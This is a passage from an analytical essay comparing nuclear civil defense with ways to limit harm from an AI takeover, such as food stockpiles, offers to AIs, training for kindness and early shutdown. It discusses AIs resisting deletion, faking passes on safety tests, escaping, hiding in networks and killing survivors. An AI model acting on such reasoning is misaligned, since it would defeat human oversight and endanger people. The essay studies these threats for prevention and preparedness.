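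The safest preparations are therefore those that make an attempt less likely to succeed without suggesting that a shutdown is coming soon. If governments start buying food only after an AI begins to behave strangely, the purchases would warn the AI, like the signs on the KGB's list. It could learn very little from old stockpiles about what anyone plans to do that week.

Offers to an AI could make a takeover less likely. An AI that expects people to retrain or delete it has little to lose by attempting a takeover. If it believed a promise that was worth more to it than a 30 percent chance of taking over, it would have a reason not to try. In the earlier notation, *x* would then be negative, and the offer might also reduce the harm from a takeover. Shelters never gave Soviet leaders anything they wanted, so arms control is a better precedent for these offers than civil defense.

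Making offers to AIs could reward threats. If people offer more to an AI that looks more dangerous, AIs have a reason to look dangerous, or to become dangerous before they negotiate. Fixing the terms in advance and offering them to harmless AIs as well would reduce this problem but not remove it, because an AI could always refuse and ask for more.

In his list of projects for Forethought, Finnveden suggests another protection against threats, called a surrogate goal. Suppose an AI that negotiates for people comes to care about preserving some worthless object as much as it cares about their safety. An opponent could then gain as much by threatening the object, and if the talks failed, it would destroy the object instead of hurting anyone. Finnveden wants researchers to find out when such a goal would be credible, especially while humans still make some of the decisions. That seems to be the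 main difficulty, because a hostile AI would know that the humans don't care about the object.

### Whether protection made leaders bolder

*The Effects of Nuclear War*, the 1979 study for Congress, recorded the fear that civil defense would make a nuclear war seem "survivable" and therefore more likely. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from the Cuban missile crisis. In the recording *ExComm Meeting of the NSC on the Missile Crisis*, Kennedy asked whether the government could evacuate the cities within range of the Soviet missiles before an American invasion of Cuba. He imagined 10 or 15 missiles fired in response, not an all-out war, and suggested giving five to seven days' notice. About 92 million people lived in the area, and there was shelter space for 40 million. Pittman, who ran civil defense, told him that the only protection against fallout was in the cities, so evacuees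 would have little or none.

Kennedy was considering civil defense as part of preparing an attack, as critics feared, but this doesn't show that civil defense made him more willing to attack. He may simply have wanted to protect people if he had to invade, and he didn't invade. Pittman's answer was, if anything, a small reason for caution. Advisers also told Kennedy that many emergency arrangements were possible "without too much publicity". Soviet intelligence officers who noticed them would have had good reason to worry.

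Comparing shelter budgets with the number of crises would tell us little about whether shelters make crises more likely. The confrontations over Berlin and Cuba came before the government had stocked most of its shelters, and both led it to speed up the program. Any correlation would mostly reflect governments spending more on shelters because crises frightened them.

If protection makes leaders reckless, the effect should have been strongest in the Soviet Union, which probably had blast shelters for about 110,000 leaders and officials. Yet in *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978), the CIA did not expect the program to embolden them. Burr and Savranskaya describe a 1972 exercise in which Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. According to a general who was there, Brezhnev "trembled" when asked to push a button, and he asked his defense minister whether this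 was definitely an exercise. This is only one man's recollection, but it suggests that having a bunker did not make Brezhnev feel safe.

Still, moral hazard is most worrying when shelters are for leaders. If an attack would kill 60 million people, saving 110,000 officials prevents about 0.2 percent of the deaths, so it could justify only a 0.2 percent relative rise in the probability of war. Yet these officials decide whether to take the risk. The best argument for their shelters is that surviving leaders can order retaliation, which helps to deter an attack. A private refuge for the head of an AI company has no comparable benefit.

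### Whether developers would race harder

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine the view that countries should try to build artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work) before their rivals. On that view, each country does best by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing trades some safety for speed, which raises the risk of a takeover and other catastrophes, so even the likely winner may be worse off for racing.

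Harm limitation would weaken this reply somewhat, because it makes one of those catastrophes less bad. Suppose racing would raise the chance of a takeover from 20 to 30 percent. A purely self-interested government should then race if it expects to gain more than 10 percent of what it would lose in a takeover. If a measure reduces that loss by 5 percent, the threshold falls to 9.5 percent of the original loss, which would change the decision only of a government that was already very close to racing.

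But the government's decision depends on how much protection it thinks it has. If officials wrongly believe that the measure removes half the loss, the threshold falls to 5 percent and many more governments might race. A government that did so would raise the expected loss by more than 40 percent, even after counting the measure's real benefit. T. K. Jones's remark about shovels shows the kind of confidence to avoid. Such confidence can arise without an expensive program. Greenblatt's guess that about half of people would survive a takeover is already public, and it might reassure a developer more than large food stockpiles would.

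I doubt that this is a large effect at present.

Several heads of AI companies already argue for building such systems before authoritarian countries do, without any plan for surviving a takeover. They say they fear that a rival will dominate the world, and stockpiling food wouldn't change that. People who think a takeover is very unlikely also have little reason to care how bad it would be.

Moral hazard is a problem for prevention too. In the model of technology races that Hatz describes, even safety spending can raise the total risk, and the danger is especially high when competitors are closely matched. Nobody concludes from this that companies should stop safety research, so the possibility of moral hazard alone isn't enough reason to reject harm limitation.

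### Money, people and attention

Nuclear civil defense was never large enough to divert much from deterrence. According to the National Security Council's memo, the United States was spending less than $100 million a year on it in 1977. Eisenhower's advisers had worried that shelters would take money and attention from military programs, but the military programs nearly always took priority.

AI safety has fewer specialists and less money, so the competition could be more serious. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that all current prevention work lowers the chance of a takeover from 30 to 20 percent. If every dollar is equally effective, moving a tenth of the budget to harm limitation raises the chance to 21 percent. This increase almost exactly cancels the benefit of a measure that reduces the loss from a takeover by 5 percent. If the last dollars spent on prevention achieve less than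 the first, a larger transfer could be worthwhile. If the money comes from disaster agencies that wouldn't have paid for AI safety, prevention loses nothing.

Whether planning for a takeover would draw attention away from preventing one is harder to predict. Climate researchers have tested whether hearing about a fallback makes people less willing to cut emissions, with mixed results. In a 2016 experiment by Christine Merk and colleagues with more than 650 participants, people who learned about cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere did more to reduce emissions than people who hadn't, apparently because they found the idea threatening. In a 2017 survey experiment with about a thousand American adults, Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found that reading about some ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air made climate change seem less dangerous, which indirectly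 lowered support for cutting emissions.

Plans for living under a misaligned AI sound more like the frightening fallback than the reassuring one, so they might increase support for prevention. But these experiments tested how ordinary people react to a short text, which is very weak evidence about how executives would decide whether to delay a product while a competitor catches up.

### Measures that could serve both aims

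Research on how training shapes an AI's dispositions has the best chance of helping with both prevention and damage limitation. It might produce AIs that accept correction, which would help prevent a takeover, or only less spiteful ones, which could make a takeover less harmful. It overlaps with ordinary alignment research, so it shouldn't pull many people away from prevention. It also gives developers little reason to feel safe unless they exaggerate the results.

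Food and medical supplies would also serve both aims if they made a shutdown easier to order. Governments should build them up in quiet times and describe them, accurately, as ordinary disaster supplies. Offers to AIs could lower the probability of a takeover more than either of these, but a badly designed offer could raise it, so offers need much more testing before anyone relies on them.

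## Whether harm can be limited once an AI is in control

Stocking food or training AIs to be less spiteful may be safe without saving anyone. Fallout shelters were cheap because radioactive dust decays at the same rate whether or not people shelter from it. Defending cities against missiles cost far more because Soviet planners could respond by adding decoys or attacking undefended towns. Even shelters became less useful when the attacker targeted the people in them. In 1978 the American arms control agency estimated that aiming at Soviet evacuees would roughly double the deaths. How much similar measures would help in an AI takeover therefore depends heavily on whether the AI would kill people as a side effect or on purpose.

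### Side effects that don't fade

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to everyone's death by whether anybody intended to kill. In its unintentional scenario, robots gain legal rights, take over nearly all work and come to outnumber people as consumers and voters. Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines become more profitable than crops, so farmland disappears and most of the remaining people starve. The machines also kill people who protest violently, treating them as pests, so harm that began as a side effect can become deliberate once its victims resist.

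Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to die mainly as a side effect. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the most likely outcome as an AI consuming the Earth for resources and wiping out humanity in the process. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt likewise ranked industrial expansion as the largest cause of death. In the discussion that followed, he raised his estimate of the chance that it would kill most people from about 25 percent to about 35 percent.

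Like fallout, an AI's industrial expansion wouldn't change course because someone nearby had a shelter. But fallout mostly fades within weeks. If an AI's industry doubled every year, someone who left a bunker after five years would find 32 times as much of it outside as when they went in. People also need much more specific physical conditions than machines do. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that machines can already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, so an AI could keep expanding long after the Earth had become unlivable for people.

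Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, is more hopeful about accidents. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he describes his team's study of how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change to cause human extinction, and says that none of those scenarios could happen by accident. That is reassuring about those three threats, but the team didn't study an economy that gradually covers the farmland.

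### Refuges and stockpiles

Whether a refuge or a store of food would help depends on whether the danger responds to it and whether the danger eventually passes.

| Danger | Responds to protection? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| Fallout | no | mostly within weeks |
| Pathogen released in a takeover attempt | not by itself | perhaps, if the attempt fails |
| Power or network shutdown ordered by people | no | when people restore service |
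| Industrial expansion | no | no |
| Deliberate killing of survivors | yes | no |

An AI might release a pathogen to kill everyone, but its spread would not be directed toward people who had hidden from it. Vermeer calculates that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of pathogens might be even deadlier. The main obstacle to killing everyone would be communities that isolated themselves, which would be easier with stored food.

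The AI might then attack the survivors. RAND's full report, as quoted by The Sociable, considers a less lethal pathogen combined with nuclear strikes on any surviving population centers. Isolation would also fail if the AI released a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, which Vermeer's team thought could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) explains that a refuge helps only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can help civilization recover in a way that people outside could not. He thought refuges would be of little use against a runaway AI, because it could probably destroy any survivors easily.

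Better-built refuges may not protect people from an AI. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, consider isolation from the Earth's surface the gold standard for a refuge. This makes sense for an asteroid impact, but robots can operate underwater or in space more easily than people can.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares gives a reason for an AI to kill survivors deliberately. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. If he is right, an AI would most want to find places like a bunker full of engineers and computers, with a plan for rebuilding civilization. A village with a full granary would be much less of a threat. Food spread among millions of homes may therefore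 protect people better than a few elaborate refuges, even though the refuges would be more useful after an asteroid strike.

It isn't clear that an AI would want to kill so many people. One reader told Soares that the chance of billions of deaths was closer to 50 percent than to 99 percent. Readers of Greenblatt's notes argued that coup leaders spare most people because they want someone to rule, whereas an AI wouldn't need subjects. Greenblatt replied that mass killing could provoke a stronger response while the AI was still vulnerable, and might add almost nothing to its chances once it was secure. He also asked whether killing 90 percent of people would improve its odds much more than killing 30 percent.

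Whether harm can be limited once an AI is in control probably depends partly on whether robots can replace human workers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that an AI that still depended on human labor could pay people to work for it or covertly influence their leaders. Such an AI would have a practical reason to keep people alive until robots could replace them.

Soares thinks several causes would each be enough to kill everyone. If so, protecting against only one of them would do little. If industrial expansion and deliberate killing each had an independent 95 percent chance of killing everyone, eliminating one would raise the chance that anyone survives from 0.25 percent to 5 percent. If each chance were 25 percent instead, eliminating one would raise it from about 56 percent to 75 percent. People who are sure that a takeover would be fatal therefore have less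 reason to pay for harm limitation than people who are only fairly worried about it.

### The no-cities doctrine and an AI's restraint

People who can't hide from an AI or defend themselves depend on it choosing to spare them. The nearest nuclear counterpart is McNamara's no-cities doctrine, which also depended on the opponent's restraint. Restraint would have been risky for the Soviets, who stood to lose the missiles they held back.

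During a struggle for control, an AI might also have reason to abandon restraint, if sparing people made it more likely to lose. Once it had won, it would give up almost nothing by sparing them, but people would no longer have anything like McNamara's reserve of missiles to punish it for killing them.

David Matolcsi proposes a substitute for that reserve in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He wants any civilization that succeeds in building a safe superintelligence to simulate many societies on the verge of building AI. Some of the simulated AIs will take over. Those that then leave people free and unharmed get ten real planets, and the rest get at most a server to run on. An AI that had just taken over our world couldn't be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations.

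Sparing people would cost the AI one planet if its world is real and gain it ten if its world is a simulation. If it puts the probability of a simulation at *p*, and values each planet equally, sparing people is the better choice when

10*p* > 1 − *p*

which means that *p* has to be above one eleventh, or about 9 percent.

Soares doubted that people succeed often enough to provide the resources for this. He calculated that if success would have taken 75 lucky coin flips, the civilizations that got them would have barely a single star to offer for the ones that didn't. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are anywhere near that bad.

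A reader of Greenblatt's notes raised a different problem, which also affects Pascal's argument for believing in God. There may be many possible powers to please, and they may want different things. Some might reward keeping people in stasis or in a pleasant zoo more than letting them live freely.

The arithmetic of Matolcsi's plan is sound, but the plan works only if the AI believes in distant benefactors and correctly guesses what they want. McNamara's deterrent was easier to believe in because he could point to real submarines.

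Developers can shape an AI's dispositions before it has any power, whereas McNamara had to deal with Soviet leaders as they were. In the discussion of his notes, Greenblatt put the chance that an AI would care enough about people for its own reasons to spare them at about 35 percent. He thought trade with outside powers was about 75 percent likely to give it sufficient reason to do so, but only if the AI cared about such trades and nobody offered more for something else. Training can more directly raise the chance that an AI cares about people than the chance that trade protects them.

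It is hard to tell whether training an AI to spare people has worked. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an AI weaker than people would have good reason to hide its own goals and pretend to share people's. Suppose half of all trained models would spare people, and all of those pass a test for it. If 80 percent of the others fake a pass, there is only a 56 percent chance that a model that passes would spare people. If only 20 percent fake it, the chance is 83 percent.

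But if a kind AI takes over, its kindness helps people even if no test had detected it. Developers need reliable tests much more when they decide whether to release a model. For limiting harm, a training method that probably makes AIs a little kinder is worth using, as long as nobody treats the test results as permission to take more risk.

### Survival without recovery

Kahn gave the number of years the economy would take to recover in each of his postwar states, but people might never recover from a completed AI takeover. Survivors of a nuclear war could choose a government, rebuild factories and eventually undo much of the damage, while people spared by an AI might never regain control.

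*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes permanent disempowerment from extinction and from the irreversible collapse of civilization. Disempowered people could remain alive and even prosperous but lose all meaningful influence over the long-term future, with no realistic way to regain it.

Matolcsi asks an AI to let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, have children and work on improving the planet. The AI would intervene only to keep them from destroying themselves, mainly by stopping them from building another dangerous AI. He would consider this far better than death, but he sympathizes with people who would still call it a huge tragedy because humanity would lose the rest of the universe.

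An AI might also spare people in a way that many of them would hate, by keeping only digital copies of their minds. Greenblatt estimates that this might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, compared with up to a billionth for preserving the Earth. An AI that cared only very slightly about people might therefore keep only the copies.

The permanence of an AI takeover is a strong reason to put prevention first, but it also makes the conditions survivors live under more important. Survivors of a nuclear war could gradually improve bad conditions themselves, but if nobody can remove the AI, the way it treats people at the beginning may continue for a very long time.

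Suppose 4 billion people survive a takeover and the population stays at that level for a thousand years. A measure that makes each year of life 1 percent better adds the equivalent of 40 billion years of life, as much as saving a billion people who each have 40 years left to live. The numbers are invented, and the benefit depends on the AI not changing how it treats people for a thousand years. Still, someone who believes that control would be permanent shouldn't dismiss small improvements in that treatment.

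### What people can test

American planners could correct their ideas about fallout after the Bravo test, but after a completed AI takeover, people would no longer be free to apply what they had learned. *ARCHES* says that without a rigorous theory of what keeps humanity safe, it is hard to tell how much risk a particular AI system poses or how much of that risk further safety work would remove.

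Like nuclear planners, people can't test everything about an AI takeover, but they can measure parts of the problem. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend separately examining each step from an initial failure to a permanent catastrophe, since evidence for one step doesn't establish the rest. Engineers can, for example, check whether a physical switch cuts the power to a data center, and governments can rehearse delivering food without computer networks.

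The AI itself is the hardest part to test because, unlike fallout, it may behave differently while someone is measuring it.

### When the attacker has a larger budget

The cost-exchange ratio was useful in the Cold War because both countries had limited budgets, and the United States, with its larger economy, could afford a somewhat unfavorable ratio. If an AI had ten times the resources of everyone opposing it, people would have to hold the ratio to 0.1 to spend the same share of their resources as the AI. The best ratio in Kent's study, for fallout shelters, was about 0.7.

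An AI might not need to be much smarter than people to gain such an advantage. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with human-level abilities could quickly come to rival all of human civilization in numbers and resources. After a takeover, the ratio would no longer matter, because the AI would control the defenders' budget as well as its own.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) says people might still be able to defend themselves against a superintelligence by protecting the systems it would want to use against them. It argues that even a superintelligence would not necessarily see everything, and that an AI could become superintelligent well before it became invulnerable.

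Some defenses also take so little effort that a large budget barely helps the attacker. A machine guessing a trillion trillion keys a second would need about five million years on average to find the 128-bit key to a digital lock. Adding one more bit would double that time with almost no extra work for the defender.

An AI would try to steal the key or persuade someone to hand it over, since attacking the lock this way would be foolish. Kent's Soviet planner similarly attacked undefended towns to avoid a defended city. Gruetzemacher would still consider that an improvement, because persuasion is less certain to work than hacking and the AI might get caught. He also wants governments to monitor equipment used to engineer pathogens, so that an AI with a good design for one would still have trouble making it.

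These are reasons for optimism before a takeover, while people still control the keys and the laboratories, but they offer very little once people have lost control of both.

### Early shutdown

The closest AI counterpart to counterforce is shutting down a dangerous system before it can use the resources it needs to take over. If this works, there is no takeover, so early shutdown is prevention even in an emergency.

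Attacking missile silos can save lives only if the missiles have not yet been launched, and timing also matters when acting against an AI. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable AI has escaped but before it has spread widely, when it still depends on computers and networks that people can identify.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes shutdown as the last of several chances to stop a superintelligence. People could act earlier, while it still depends on them for resources, before they fully automate the economy, or before anyone gives it access to weapons of mass destruction. By the time they try to shut it down, it may be so embedded in power grids and financial networks that turning it off would disrupt society. It would also have expected the attempt and prepared for it.

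However, early shutdown avoids one of counterforce's worst problems, which was that it pressured the other side to fire first. A company that turns off its own misbehaving model threatens no foreign government, and if the alarm is false, the company loses some money and time. It can therefore act on much weaker evidence than a president considering a first strike could.

### Incidents that people can recover from

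Civil defense is most useful as a guide to incidents that do serious damage but leave people able to regain control. Gruetzemacher describes a mild example in which an AI agent spreads malware from a data center. Its operators detect it, shut it down and move later tests to a more secure environment. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July 2026 was broadly similar. Gruetzemacher also cites an episode from January 2026 as an example of AI agents coordinating without a central plan. Neither incident required anyone to shut down a national network or distribute emergency food.

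In a more serious incident, officials might have to do both. Gruetzemacher suggests that they use a drastic measure only when the damage from the AI is about as large as the damage the measure would cause. Days without digital networks could break the supply chains for food and medicine. He considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, although he says no government has acted on their work. At the grain price used earlier, $250 a ton, a month's supply of grain for every American would cost about $1.6 billion, not including storage.

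Here stored food would work much like a fallout shelter. The immediate danger is the shutdown, which doesn't change with how much food people have and ends when engineers restore service. If the cause was an accident in which AI systems interacted too quickly, a month's food might be enough, because the problem stops once operators disconnect them.

Shutting down the networks might not be enough against an AI that was hiding and waiting. Restoring them could bring the AI back, so officials might have to keep them off until they found it, and in the worst case indefinitely. The length of the emergency would then depend on how well the AI hid. Fallout, by contrast, decays at a known rate, so the Gaither panel could plan on supplies for two or three weeks.

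It may also be hard to tell when an incident has become a takeover. A nuclear war would be obvious, but Gruetzemacher includes a slow form of lost control in which people come to depend on AI over many years and forget how to manage without it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing over decisions isn't permanent disempowerment as long as people can take them back. A country could gradually lose that ability while its shops were full and its emergency food was unused.
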